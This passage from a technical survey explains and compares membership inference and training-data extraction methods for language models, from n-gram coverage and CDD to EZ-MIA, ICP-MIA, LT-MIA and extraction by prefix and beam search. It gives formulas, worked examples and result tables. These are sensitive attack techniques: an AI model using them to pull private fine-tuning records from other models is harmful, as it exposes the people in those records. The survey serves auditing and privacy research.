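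### TÜLU and its fine-tuning data

Researchers made the TÜLU family of models by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA models on a public mixture of instruction datasets, so the records in that mixture are known members. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* tests whether sampled text can be used to distinguish 924 of these records from 928 non-members.

The prefix contained only the user's first message. The team sampled 50 responses to each message at a temperature of 1.0, compared them with the reference response and kept the highest similarity score. Temperature controls the randomness of sampling. A temperature of 1.0 uses the model's own probabilities, while 0 always selects the most probable token. The table compares the resulting AUC with that of a plain loss test, which needs token probabilities.

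| Model | AUC, n-gram coverage | AUC, loss |
|---|---|---|
| TÜLU 7B | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| TÜLU 13B | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| TÜLU 30B | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| TÜLU 65B | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| TÜLU 1.1 7B | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| TÜLU 1.1 13B | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| TÜLU 1.1 70B | 0.79 | 0.86 |

With access only to text, AUC was 0.05 to 0.07 lower. The longest common substring did worse than coverage on every model, probably because it counts only one match. The team also ran DE-COP, an earlier text-only test that asks the model to pick the true passage from among paraphrases of it. Its AUC on the TÜLU models was between 0.43 and 0.52, no better than guessing.

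The AUCs in the table probably overstate how well the tests detect membership, because the members and non-members came from different datasets. The members came from seven sources, including Dolly, ShareGPT and Flan V2, and the non-members from five others, such as Baize and Stanford Alpaca, which TÜLU's developers had considered but left out. The team matched the two groups by length, but a distribution shift remains because the datasets also differ in style, task and difficulty.

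Running the same test on the original LLaMA models would show how much of the AUC comes from such differences. If LLaMA 7B already separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.65 before fine-tuning, 0.79 would be much less impressive. The comparison between coverage and loss is more trustworthy than either figure alone, because both tests used the same records.

The team studied the test's settings separately, on book excerpts with GPT-3.5-Turbo. More samples gave better results because rare close matches were more likely to appear. A temperature near 1.0 worked best, since samples at low temperatures are too alike to reveal a text the model produces only occasionally, and samples at high temperatures no longer reflect which text is probable under the model.

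A prefix of half the excerpt worked best. A longer prefix gives the model more context but leaves less text to compare, because the total number of tokens per sample was fixed. These findings concern books in pretraining data and may not apply to instruction records, where the instruction usually determines the prefix.

### Agreement among the samples

A tester can also look for memorisation without the suffix, by checking whether the model's samples resemble each other. CDD (contamination detection via output distribution), from *Generalization or Memorization* (2024), does this to test whether a model was trained on the questions of a benchmark used to evaluate it. A model that has memorised an answer should keep producing it, even when the sampling is random.

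Sela (2026), in *No Memorization, No Detection*, sets out the procedure. The tester first generates one answer at temperature 0, then 50 more at a temperature of 0.8, and cuts each off after 100 tokens. The edit distance between two answers is the smallest number of tokens that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other. A sample counts as close if it is within about five edits of the first answer, and then

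peakedness = (number of close samples) / 50.

The original threshold was 0.01. A single close sample gives a peakedness of 0.02, so one is enough to flag the question.

*Generalization or Memorization* reports that CDD beat other detection methods by 21.8% to 30.2% on average. Sela examined when it fails, using three small Pythia models with 70 to 410 million parameters. Sela drew 500 school-level maths problems at random from one dataset for the main experiment. Of these, 300 served as ordinary fine-tuning data, 100 were added to that data in 1, 5 or 10 copies, and 100 were left out. Sela then tested whether CDD could tell the last two groups apart, a task where guessing would be right half the time. Because the split was random, differences between the problems themselves can't explain a success.

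The table gives the accuracy for the largest model after three passes. Perplexity, the comparison method, is a form of the loss and needs token probabilities.

| Fine-tuning method | Copies of each problem | Accuracy, CDD | Accuracy, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 8 | 10 | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 5 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 10 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
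| Full | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Full | 5 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| Full | 10 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

After full fine-tuning on a single copy, perplexity identified every problem correctly, while CDD did no better than chance. Training had clearly changed the probabilities of these problems, but not enough to make the model repeat the same answer. CDD began to work only when the samples became nearly identical, and the change was abrupt. Across the three datasets Sela tried, accuracy for this model exceeded 0.55 in 7 of 27 conditions with CDD and in 26 with perplexity. Sela chose CDD's threshold on the same problems used to evaluate it, which should have helped CDD.

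Sela's models were far smaller than those people use in practice. *Generalization or Memorization* had tested CDD on models of about 7 billion parameters, where memorisation is easier. Sela also found that CDD was more accurate on larger models when fine-tuning used LoRA at rank 256, more passes and more copies. So the failures may be less common in large models, though the method doesn't rule them out.

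CDD can also flag a question the model never trained on, because a good model will give the same answer every time if only one answer is sensible. Unlike a measure that uses the suffix, CDD doesn't show whether the repeated answer is the one in the dataset.

### Why whole continuations drift

These tests do much worse on pretraining data. For *A Statistical and Multi-Perspective Revisiting of the Membership Inference Attack*, Chen, Han and Miyao (2024) ran 4,860 experiments per test, varying model size, subject area and text length. The members came from the training set of the Pile, a large public text collection, and the non-members from its test set. A version of SaMIA that compares meanings reached an AUC above 0.55 in 218 of the experiments (4.5%), and CDD did so in 63 (1.3%). Their best single results were 0.647 and 0.604, respectively.

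The N-Gram Coverage Attack had an AUC of 0.53 or 0.54 on the Pile. The plain loss test was hardly better, at 0.54 to 0.56, so the difficulty is mostly that pretraining leaves a weak trace.

But Yi and Li (2026), in *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild*, identify a weakness in the sampling. When a model writes a whole continuation, each word depends on the words it has already written. In the lighthouse example, the model wrote "cleaned" where the suffix has "painted". It was then continuing a sentence about cleaning, so "the door green" was unlikely to follow. The model might have assigned those words a very high probability after "painted", but the test doesn't measure that.

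Exact matches become rarer as the text gets longer. Even if a model gives every word of a suffix a probability of 0.8, a sample will match the first ten words only about 11% of the time, and the first 50 words about once in 70,000 samples.

### Sampling one word at a time

To keep the model from drifting away from the candidate text, the tester samples only the next word. The tester gives the model the true text up to some point, samples the next word many times, and compares the samples with the word that actually comes next. The tester then adds the true word to the prompt, whatever the model produced, and repeats the process for the following word.

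Yi and Li's version, SimMIA, gives partial credit for a word with a similar meaning, because exact matches are rare when the vocabulary is large. It also measures how the scores change when the tester puts several known non-members in front of the text. This prefix tends to disturb the model's predictions more for members than for non-members.

Niu and colleagues developed the idea further in WPMIA (word-level probability membership inference attack), which estimates the log-probability of the text from samples alone. For each word x of the text, the tester samples M next words and computes

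estimated probability of x = (1/M) × (sum of K over the M sampled words), with K = exp((cos − 1)/τ).

Here cos is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of x and the sampled word, and τ sets how much partial credit an inexact match gets. A value of about 0.2 worked well. At 0.2, an exact match counts as 1, a word with a cosine of 0.8 counts as 0.37, and a word with a cosine of 0.2 counts as 0.02.

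Suppose the next word is "house". Of ten samples, three are "house", two are "home", with a cosine of 0.8, and five are unrelated words with a cosine of 0.2. The three exact matches contribute 3, the two near matches 0.74 in total and the five unrelated words 0.09 in total. The estimate is therefore (3 + 0.74 + 0.09)/10, or about 0.38, while exact matching would give 0.3. The result isn't a true probability, since the estimates for all possible words add up to more than 1, but it avoids most of the zeros that exact matching produces when the tester can draw only a few samples.

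The tester takes the logarithm of each estimate, after adding a tiny constant so that it is never zero, and averages over the words. The result, LL, is an estimate of the average log-probability that a tester with token probabilities could calculate directly. WPMIA computes it three times: for the text alone, after a prefix of known non-members, and after a prefix of known members. The final score is

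S = (LL after non-members − LL after members) / LL alone.

All three values are normally negative. If they are −2.4, −1.9 and −2.0, the score is 0.25. A higher score is stronger evidence of membership.

Niu and colleagues compared the text-only tests on WikiMIA, a benchmark of Wikipedia passages. The table shows the average AUC over four open models with 6.7 to 20 billion parameters.

| Length of passage | SaMIA | SimMIA | WPMIA |
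|---|---|---|---|
| 32 words | 0.575 | 0.724 | 0.848 |
| 64 words | 0.641 | 0.729 | 0.845 |
| 128 words | 0.656 | 0.709 | 0.817 |

Almost all of WPMIA's advantage comes from the prefixes. On Pythia-6.9B, the estimated log-probability alone had AUCs of 0.588, 0.554 and 0.620 at the three lengths, about the same as SaMIA's. Adding both prefixes raised the AUC to about 0.85. The estimate alone can't be expected to do much better than the true loss, which had AUCs of only 0.600 to 0.652 on this model in Yi and Li's tests.

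In SimMIA, word-by-word sampling and the prefix seem to depend on each other. When Yi and Li kept the prefix but went back to sampling whole continuations, the AUC on the same model fell from 0.70–0.75 to 0.48–0.56. When they kept word-by-word sampling but dropped the prefix, it fell to 0.54–0.57.

The prefixes also make the results harder to interpret. WikiMIA's members are passages from before 2017 and its non-members are from 2023 or later, so the groups differ in date too. Maricato found that a simple classifier using only the words of the passages, without querying a model, separates the two groups with an AUC of 0.97. A prefix of recent articles could make another recent article more probable simply because they cover similar subjects.

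Niu and colleagues found that the prefixes must be correctly labelled and similar in kind to the candidate texts. The AUC at 32 words fell from 0.848 to 0.487 when they swapped three of the seven examples in each prefix, and to 0.565 when they used correctly labelled computer code instead. We would expect both results if the score detects membership, but also if it detects the date.

WPMIA also appeared to work on commercial models. A newer benchmark of the same design used events from 2015 and 2016 as members and events from 2025 as non-members. On this benchmark, WPMIA's AUC was 0.910 for GPT-5-Chat, 0.782 for Gemini-2.5-Flash and 0.663 for Claude-4.5-Haiku. These figures come from about 240 short passages, with ten samples per word.

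They may also be unstable. Yi and Li report an AUC of 0.867 for SimMIA on Claude-4.5-Haiku, but Niu and colleagues got 0.605 when they ran it on the same model and benchmark. That difference is too large to be explained by the small number of passages. The choice of prefix can't easily explain it either, since random prefixes changed SimMIA's AUC by only a few points in Yi and Li's tests.

These tests of SimMIA and WPMIA all use pretraining data, and how well the two methods detect fine-tuning data is an open question. Fine-tuning data should leave a stronger trace, which would help detection, but the methods would be awkward to use because an owner who suspects that a developer fine-tuned a model on private records usually has no confirmed members to put in a prefix. Synthetic prefixes could replace them, and WPMIA still reached an AUC of 0.753 at 32 words when it used synthetic prefixes.

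The method also takes many more requests than SaMIA, which needs ten, because the tester must sample every word in three contexts. A 32-word passage needs about 960 requests with ten samples per word in each context, or about 9,600 with the 100 samples used in the tests on open models.

A commercial service can remove much of this effort by returning the probabilities of the tokens it generates. When Yi and Li used these probabilities from GPT-4.1-mini, again on pretraining data, SimMIA's AUC rose to 0.937, from 0.853 with text alone.

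## How much more do token probabilities reveal?

The simplest test that uses token probabilities is the loss test, which tends to flag easy texts whether or not the model trained on them. Ilić and colleagues ran it on GPT-2 after full fine-tuning on AG News, a set of short news texts. Its AUC was 0.742, but at an FPR of 1%, where the threshold has to be strict enough to exclude easy non-members, the test identified only 2.0% of members.

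Averaging the loss over the text also discards most of the information in the probabilities. A 128-token text has a separate probability for nearly every token, and a tester who has the base model can see how fine-tuning changed each one. Several newer tests use these individual changes and identify many more members.

### Correcting for easy texts

The zlib score divides the loss by the size of the text after compression with zlib, a standard compression program:

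zlib score = loss / (compressed size in bytes).

A low score suggests membership. Repetitive text has a low loss but also compresses well, so dividing by its compressed size raises its score. However, zlib only detects repeated strings, so a famous quotation compresses no better than any other sentence, even though most language models predict it easily.

Min-K% uses only the tokens that the model found hardest to predict:

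Min-K% score = average log-probability of the k% of tokens with the lowest probability.

With k = 20, a common setting, the score for a 100-token text uses only its 20 least probable tokens. The idea is that an unseen text is more likely to contain a few very surprising words. However, an unseen text of common words can still be misclassified as a member. A variant, Min-K%++, adjusts for how uncertain the model was at each position, which requires the probabilities of all possible next tokens.

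The comparison with a reference model is a simple subtraction:

reference score = (loss under the reference model) − (loss under the fine-tuned model).

An easy text has a low loss under both the fine-tuned model and the reference model, so its reference score stays near zero. Ilić and colleagues used the base model as the reference and compared the tests on nine combinations of model and dataset. The average AUC was about 0.65 for both the plain loss and zlib, 0.62 for Min-K%++ and 0.78 for the reference score, so only the reference score clearly improved on the plain loss.

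The base model is an imperfect reference because it hasn't learned the style and subject of the fine-tuning data. SPV-MIA, an earlier test, is designed to fix this with a better reference model. The tester prompts the fine-tuned model with short pieces of text and fine-tunes a new reference model on its output. Ideally, the reference model learns the general features of the fine-tuning data but not the individual records. The tester then slightly rewords the candidate text several times and measures how much more probable the original is than the rewordings under each model. If the candidate was in the fine-tuning data, the difference should be larger under the fine-tuned model than under the reference model.

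SPV-MIA's average AUC over the nine combinations was 0.84. The method requires a lot of computation, since it involves training a model and then running about 42 model evaluations for each candidate text. It is also unclear how much the special reference model contributes. When Ilić and colleagues tried a reference model of this kind with their own test, the AUC was 0.891, compared with 0.895 for the base model.

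### Window-based comparison

In *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) examined why average losses work so poorly. They fully fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on synthetic lessons in the style of Khan Academy and measured how the loss on each token changed. Across about 10 million tokens, fine-tuning lowered the loss by an average of 0.393 on members and 0.331 on non-members. The difference is small, and a few extreme values can hide it in any one text.

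The extreme values are mostly large improvements, which were poor evidence of membership. A token's loss usually falls sharply because the token (a technical term that appears in many lessons, for example) is typical of the whole dataset, so the model also predicts it better in non-members. Members and non-members differed most clearly among tokens that the model predicted *worse* after fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues suggest that making common features of the data more probable forces the model to make other tokens less probable, and that training on a text partly protects that text's tokens from this drop.

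Their test, WBC (window-based comparison), therefore counts how often the loss fell and ignores by how much. It needs the loss on every token of the candidate text from both the fine-tuned model and a reference model, preferably the base model. The steps are:

1. For each token, subtract the fine-tuned model's loss from the base model's loss. A positive result means that fine-tuning made the token more probable.
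2. Slide a window of w tokens along the text and add up the results inside it at each position.
3. Compute the share of windows with a positive sum.
4. Repeat this for ten window sizes from 2 to 40 tokens and average the shares.

Two invented six-token texts show the effect with a window of three tokens.

| Text | Change at each token | Average change | Windows with a positive sum |
|---|---|---|---|
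| Member | +0.3, −0.1, +0.2, +0.1, −0.1, +0.2 | 0.10 | 4 of 4 |
| Non-member | +3.0, −0.2, −0.1, −0.2, −0.1, −0.2 | 0.37 | 1 of 4 |

A single technical term gives the non-member the higher average, but that term affects only one window. In a longer text, it could affect up to three windows of this size, or 40 of the largest size, which is why large windows work less well.

On the Khan Academy texts, WBC identified 14.6% of members at an FPR of 1%, compared with 4.9% for SPV-MIA and 3.7% for a simple ratio of the two models' losses. Its AUC was 0.837. When Chen and colleagues averaged the window sums instead of counting positive ones, the AUC fell to 0.705. Without the reference model, it fell to 0.569.

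The windows are more likely to work by averaging out some of the noise across a few neighbouring tokens than by finding memorised phrases. Chen and colleagues checked whether extreme changes occurred close together and found them scattered almost at random in both members and non-members.

WBC needs long texts, because a short one contains few windows. Its AUC was 0.606 when it used only the first 64 tokens of each text. WBC also depends on the reference model. When Chen and colleagues replaced the base model with GPT-J, which has a different architecture and splits text into tokens differently, the AUC fell to 0.673, slightly below that of the simple ratio. On WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles, the AUC was 0.784, but WBC identified only 2.8% of members at an FPR of 1%.

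### The Error Zone score

EZ-MIA, the test by Ilić and colleagues, requires the same access as WBC and also requires knowing whether each token was the fine-tuned model's top prediction. It uses only the tokens that this model predicted incorrectly and measures how fine-tuning changed their probabilities.

For each wrongly predicted position, the tester computes the shift

δ = log(probability after fine-tuning) − log(probability before fine-tuning),

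where both probabilities are those of the true token. P is the sum of the upward shifts and N is the total size of the downward shifts. The Error Zone score is

EZ = P / N.

Suppose the candidate text is "Marta sold her blue canoe to Ines". The table gives invented probabilities for the six words after "Marta", treating each word as one token.

| True token | Probability before | Probability after | Top prediction after fine-tuning? | δ |
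|---|---|---|---|---|
| sold | 0.05 | 0.10 | No | +0.69 |
| her | 0.60 | 0.66 | Yes | not used |
| blue | 0.01 | 0.03 | No | +1.10 |
| canoe | 0.02 | 0.03 | No | +0.41 |
| to | 0.50 | 0.55 | Yes | not used |
| Ines | 0.004 | 0.003 | No | −0.29 |

The upward shifts add up to P = 0.69 + 1.10 + 0.41 = 2.20, and the only downward shift gives N = 0.29. The score is 2.20 / 0.29, or about 7.6. If the sentence had not been in the fine-tuning data, the shifts at the same four positions might have been +0.1, −0.2, +0.1 and −0.3. Then P would be 0.2, N would be 0.5 and the score would be 0.4.

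In this example, "blue" became three times as probable, but the model still ranks other words higher, so "blue" would rarely appear in its output. A tester who can read the probabilities can see the increase.

Wrongly predicted tokens are useful because training usually raises their scores more than those of correctly predicted tokens. A training step raises the model's internal score for the true token by an amount proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. The increase is proportional to 0.40 for "her", which has a probability of 0.60, and to 0.99 for "blue", which has a probability of 0.01. Only texts in the training data get this direct increase, so members and non-members should differ most on tokens where it is large.

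Ilić and colleagues tested this on GPT-2-XL, fine-tuned on XSum news articles. Using only wrongly predicted tokens gave an AUC of 0.895, compared with 0.797 using only correctly predicted ones. The benefit is limited because a token that the model memorises well enough to predict correctly no longer counts towards the score.

The ratio itself matters less. It is meant to make volatile and stable texts comparable, because doubling every shift leaves P / N unchanged. But the share of wrongly predicted tokens that became more probable did slightly better than the ratio, with an AUC of 0.904, and the average shift did worse, at 0.877. Counting improvements also worked better than averaging them in WBC's results.

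The table shows the share of members each test caught at an FPR of 1% in the main experiments.

| Dataset | Model and fine-tuning method | Loss | Reference score | SPV-MIA | EZ-MIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText | GPT-2, full | 4.1% | 5.2% | 17.5% | 66.3% |
| WikiText | Llama-2-7B, LoRA | 1.7% | 2.5% | 5.4% | 9.4% |
| AG News | GPT-2, full | 2.0% | 2.0% | 18.1% | 39.4% |
| AG News | Llama-2-7B, LoRA | 1.6% | 3.8% | 15.8% | 46.7% |
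| XSum | GPT-2, full | 5.5% | 14.7% | 31.4% | 82.6% |
| XSum | Llama-2-7B, LoRA | 1.9% | 5.5% | 5.3% | 17.6% |

The reference score and EZ-MIA use the same two models, so the difference in their results comes entirely from how they combine the token probabilities. On WikiText with GPT-2, that difference is 61 percentage points. At the stricter false-positive rate of 0.1%, EZ-MIA identified 14.0% of members in the same setting, and SPV-MIA identified 1.8%.

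EZ-MIA's errors depend partly on text length. In a test with texts of varying length, the non-members it wrongly flagged as members averaged 94 tokens, compared with 363 for all non-members. A short text has few wrongly predicted tokens, so N can be close to zero by chance, which makes the ratio very large. The members it missed were longer than average, at 430 tokens compared with 354.

The test also failed on emails from Enron, the collapsed energy company. Across four models, the AUC was between 0.721 and 0.886, but the TPR at an FPR of 1% was only 1.7% to 3.4%. Most members scored higher than most non-members, but some non-members had the highest scores. One possible reason is that people quote and forward emails, so some non-members may contain text from members.

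### In-context probing

WBC and EZ-MIA both need a reference model. *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Lu, Chi and colleagues, 2025) proposes ICP-MIA, a test that needs only the fine-tuned model's token probabilities. The test estimates how much the model could still improve on the candidate text.

The reasoning is that further training lowers the loss less on examples the model has already learned. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for two passes over HealthCareMagic, a set of medical questions and answers, then briefly trained it further on a mix of 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members. The loss fell by an average of 0.368 on the non-members but only 0.125 on the members.

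An outsider usually can't train the model further, so ICP-MIA imitates a training step by adding a related example, called a probe, to the prompt. The tester measures the log-probability of the response in the candidate record with and without the probe:

score for one probe = (log-probability without the probe) − (log-probability with the probe).

The tester tries several probes and keeps the lowest score, which comes from the probe that raises the response's log-probability most. Scores closer to zero suggest membership. For example, a non-member's response might go from a log-probability of −60 on its own to −45 with the best probe, for a score of −15. A member's response might go from −30 to −27, for a score of −3.

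The tester can use similar records from a public dataset as probes, or make probes from the candidate record by masking random words in the response or having another model reword it. Masking worked best when it removed about 30% to 70% of the words. With less masking, the model can work out the answer from the probe whether or not it was fine-tuned on the record, and with much more, the probe contains almost no information.

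Prompting is only a rough substitute for training. In a check with probes from a similar medical dataset, the improvement from a probe had a rank correlation of 0.547 with the improvement from a real training step. The correlation was generally weaker for models without instruction tuning, which make less use of examples in the prompt, and it almost disappeared when the probes came from unrelated data.

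The table shows the TPR at an FPR of 1% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct after two passes of full fine-tuning. MedInstruct contains medical instructions, and CNN-DM contains news articles with summaries. The ICP-MIA column shows results for probes made from the candidate record. SPV-MIA had an advantage here because its reference model was trained on held-out records from the same dataset.

| Dataset | Loss | Reference score (base model) | SPV-MIA | ICP-MIA |
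|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthCareMagic | 4.2% | 1.8% | 3.4% | 17.2% |
| MedInstruct | 26.6% | 7.8% | 48.6% | 32.6% |
| CNN-DM | 8.8% | 35.4% | 60.2% | 51.8% |

ICP-MIA did much better than the simple comparison with the base model on all three datasets, and better than SPV-MIA on one. The figures are imprecise because each test set had only 500 members and 500 non-members. An FPR of 1% allows five false positives, so one or two unusual non-members can move the threshold considerably.

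ICP-MIA did worse on Pythia-2.8B, which has no instruction tuning. On CNN-DM, it identified 14.4% of members, compared with 53.1% for SPV-MIA. The test also doesn't fully solve the problem of easy texts. If a non-member's response is a single obvious word, its log-probability is already close to zero. No probe can raise it much, so the response looks like one the model has learned.

### A classifier trained on other models

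Each of these tests measures a pattern in the probabilities that its designers chose in advance. *Learning the Signature of Memorization in Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Cvejoski and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a classifier to find useful patterns. It appeared in April, three months after the EZ-MIA paper, and the two papers share most of their authors.

The new method, LT-MIA (Learned Transfer MIA), uses one classifier for all targets, whereas the classifiers of Shokri and colleagues needed shadow models of each target. The team fine-tuned ten public models on each of three text collections, producing 30 models. Because they knew which texts they had used, they could get as many labelled examples as they needed from these models.

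LT-MIA needs more access than the other tests. Both the fine-tuned model and its base model must return scores for every token in the vocabulary at each position in the text. The tester uses these scores to compute 154 numbers per position, including the loss under each model, the rank of the true token and where one model's top-ranked tokens fall in the other's ranking. A small neural network takes these numbers for the whole sequence and outputs a membership score.

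The classifier did better on new combinations of model and dataset when its training examples were more varied. Its AUC on new combinations was 0.796 when it was trained on 18,000 examples from a single combination, and 0.860 when the same number of examples came from 30 combinations. A classifier trained on only one model probably learns peculiarities of that model, which don't help with others.

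On seven new models of the usual transformer design and four new datasets, the full classifier had an average AUC of 0.908, compared with 0.887 for EZ-MIA. At an FPR of 1%, it identified 37.5% of members on average, compared with 23.0% for EZ-MIA. More than half of this lead comes from WikiText, where the classifier averaged 35.8% and EZ-MIA averaged 3.2%. On the other three datasets together, the classifier averaged 38.0% and EZ-MIA averaged 29.6%, but EZ-MIA was ahead in several cases, including GPT-2 on XSum, where it identified 86.8% of members and the classifier identified 75.6%.

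The classifier also worked on three models with designs it was not trained on, which process text quite differently from ordinary transformers. Its average AUC was 0.963 on Mamba, 0.972 on RWKV and 0.936 on RecurrentGemma. Ilić and colleagues conclude that memorisation leaves a similar pattern in any model trained to predict the next token. The simple reference score had AUCs between 0.800 and 0.915 on the same three models, which supports this conclusion.

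LT-MIA is weaker when the base model already predicts the candidate texts well, because fine-tuning then changes little. On WikiText, its AUC was only 0.781 for Llama-2-7B, whose pretraining data probably included much of Wikipedia. Mistral-7B's pretraining data probably included Wikipedia too, but the AUC for that model on the same dataset was 0.966, so prior exposure can't be the whole explanation. The results also cover only ordinary fine-tuning on example texts. It is unknown whether the classifier works after reinforcement learning from human feedback, another common training stage.

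### Why results from different papers can't be ranked

At an FPR of 1%, the headline figures are 66.3% for EZ-MIA, 51.8% for ICP-MIA, 37.5% for LT-MIA and 14.6% for WBC. Ranking the methods by these figures would mean very little, because each figure comes from different models, data and training settings.

The plain loss test is essentially the same in every paper, so its results show how much the setting matters. Members were much easier to detect in the CNN-DM experiment by Lu and colleagues, where the test's AUC was 0.929, than in the Khan Academy experiment by Chen and colleagues, where it was 0.568. Lu and colleagues also trained and scored their models only on the responses, while Chen and colleagues used whole texts of at least 512 tokens.

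Even the same test on the same model and dataset can give very different results. In the January paper, EZ-MIA identified 66.3% of members on WikiText with fully fine-tuned GPT-2. When the team repeated the experiment for the April paper, it identified 5.8%. The AUC hardly changed, falling from 0.984 to 0.971.

Two known differences could have contributed. The second experiment used half the learning rate, which should weaken memorisation. It also used only 5% of the original test set of 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members, or about 500 of each, so the threshold at an FPR of 1% depends on about five non-members. The papers don't show how much each difference contributed, but the result suggests that EZ-MIA's performance at low false positive rates is fragile.

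The learning rate may matter even when the TPR is high. On XSum with fully fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, EZ-MIA identified 99.0% of members in the January paper and 62.8% in the April paper.

A comparison within one paper is more reliable, because it runs all the tests on the same models and texts. It can still favour the authors' own method, which they know best and may have adjusted to their experiments. An independent comparison of WBC, EZ-MIA, ICP-MIA and LT-MIA on the same fine-tuned models would be much more informative than the published figures.

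### What the base model adds and what text-only access loses

Access to the base model matters most for the tests that measure change. EZ-MIA's AUC on GPT-2-XL was 0.895 with the base model as the reference. It fell to 0.789 with DistilGPT2, a smaller relative, and to 0.591 with a model with random weights. The reference doesn't have to match the base model exactly, though. The AUC was still 0.864 with a version of GPT-2-XL fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. This is useful to a tester who knows which model family the developer started from but not the exact version.

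LT-MIA's classifier also relied mainly on comparisons between the fine-tuned transformer and its base model. Scrambling the comparison features lowered the AUC by 0.390, compared with 0.259 for the features from the fine-tuned model alone. ICP-MIA shows that a tester can sometimes do well without a base model, at least when the target is good at using examples in its prompt.

Many interfaces return more than plain text but less than full probabilities, such as the probabilities of the few most likely tokens. This is a problem for EZ-MIA, which needs the true token's probability at positions where the model ranked another token higher. In the GPT-2-XL experiment, Ilić and colleagues found that the true token was missing from the model's top ten at 18.6% of all positions. An interface that returned only the top ten would hide more than a third of the positions that EZ-MIA uses.

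If the interface returns only text, the tester has to estimate the probabilities. Lu and colleagues tried this with ICP-MIA, using a method called PETAL. It measures how similar in meaning the model's generated tokens are to the true tokens, and converts that similarity into an estimated log-probability. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, how much this weakened the attack varied widely between datasets.

| Dataset | ICP-MIA's AUC with token probabilities | ICP-MIA's AUC with text only |
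|---|---|---|
| HealthCareMagic | 0.942 | 0.914 |
| MedInstruct | 0.959 | 0.781 |
| CNN-DM | 0.965 | 0.935 |

These results are limited evidence that outsiders could identify members. PETAL needs a second model with known probabilities to learn how similarity relates to probability, and Lu and colleagues used the target's own pretrained model. Someone testing a closed commercial model would have to use a less similar model. The text-only results include no TPR at a low FPR, so they don't show whether the test could identify individual members with few false accusations.

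## How much text comes out word for word, and from which training stage?

Extracting a long passage word for word is more convincing evidence of membership than a high test score, and easier to explain to a court. But it doesn't show whether the model learned the passage in fine-tuning or earlier.

### Extraction by prefix and suffix

In the standard procedure, the tester already has the text. They give the model a prefix from it, usually 50 tokens long, and check whether the model continues with exactly the next 50 tokens. Most studies use greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. This makes the output the same every time, so each text needs only one attempt.

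A single attempt can miss memorised text. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a Pythia model with 12 billion parameters. Greedy decoding reproduced the first 36 tokens of the suffix but got the 37th wrong, because the correct token was only the second most probable, and the rest of the output diverged from the text. After the correct 37th token, each remaining token of the suffix would have been the most probable one. Sampling from the 40 most probable tokens at each step had a 16.2% chance of producing the whole suffix.

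Rearranging the earlier formula for repeated attempts gives the number n needed for a chance q of at least one success:

n ≥ log(1 − q) / log(1 − p).

Here p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. A tester who has access to the model's token probabilities can calculate p without sampling. In this example, it takes 17 attempts to have a 95% chance of at least one success.

Hayes and colleagues applied this to 10,000 emails from the Enron collection, which was part of Pythia's pretraining data. The 2.8-billion-parameter model reproduced 1.3% of the suffixes by greedy decoding, but 9.04% were extractable with enough random attempts. For the 12-billion-parameter model, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%. With only a few random attempts, a user would extract less than with greedy decoding. The smaller model needed more than 17 attempts before 1.3% of the suffixes had at least an even chance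 of appearing.

With hundreds of thousands of attempts, a model might also produce a text it never trained on. Hayes and colleagues tested this with 10,000 unseen emails from a spam collection. Within 500,000 attempts per email, 0.3% of the unseen emails had at least a 90% chance of appearing, compared with 4.4% of the training emails. The gap is large, although the comparison is imperfect because spam differs from office email.

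### Near-verbatim matches

Exact matching rejects an output that differs from the original suffix by one comma. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) therefore accepts any output within a small edit distance of the suffix, such as five tokens. For one passage of *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 1 13B produced the exact suffix with a probability of 0.143. Two slightly different versions had probabilities of 0.148 and 0.067, so the probability of a near match was at least 0.358.

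A tester can't add up the probabilities of all near matches, because there are too many. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token suffix has more than a trillion versions that differ from it in at most two places. Estimating a probability of 0.001 by random sampling instead would take about 100,000 samples per passage.

Cooper and colleagues use a method based on beam search that takes less computation. At each step, the program extends each partial continuation with every likely next token, then keeps only the most probable results (20 worked well). At the end, it adds up the probabilities of the continuations that are close enough to the suffix. The true probability of a near match is at least this sum. The search takes about as much computation as drawing 20 samples.

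For 1.42% of the Wikipedia passages tested, OLMo 2 32B had a probability of at least 0.001 of producing an exact match. Counting near matches raised that share to 2.57%. In other experiments, some passages had no chance of an exact match but more than an 85% chance of a near match.

### How much fine-tuning data comes out

These results concern pretraining data. *Pandora's White-Box* (2024) reports extracting more than half of a fine-tuning set. The team fine-tuned five models on 1,000 texts, about 660 pages, and tested 500 of the texts. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each text, sampled 20 continuations, and used the ratio of the fine-tuned model's loss to the base model's to choose the one that fine-tuning had made most probable relative to the base model. The table shows how often the chosen continuation matched the next 50 tokens exactly.

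| Model | 1 pass | 2 passes | 3 passes | 4 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0% | 1.6% | 53.6% | 79.8% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0% | 1.6% | 47.2% | 87.4% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.8% | 7.8% | 59.2% | 89.8% |
| Llama-7B | 0.6% | 9.8% | 60.2% | 90.2% |
| Llama-7B-Chat | 0.4% | 14.4% | 62.2% | 89.2% |

The claim of "more than half" holds for four of the five models after three passes, but for none after two, when the highest result was 14.4%.

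Membership was detectable much earlier. *Precise Detection and Extraction of Training Data from LLMs*, the team's own summary of the work, reports that after a single pass the loss ratio identified about 95% of members at an FPR of 1%, while extraction recovered less than 1% of the texts.

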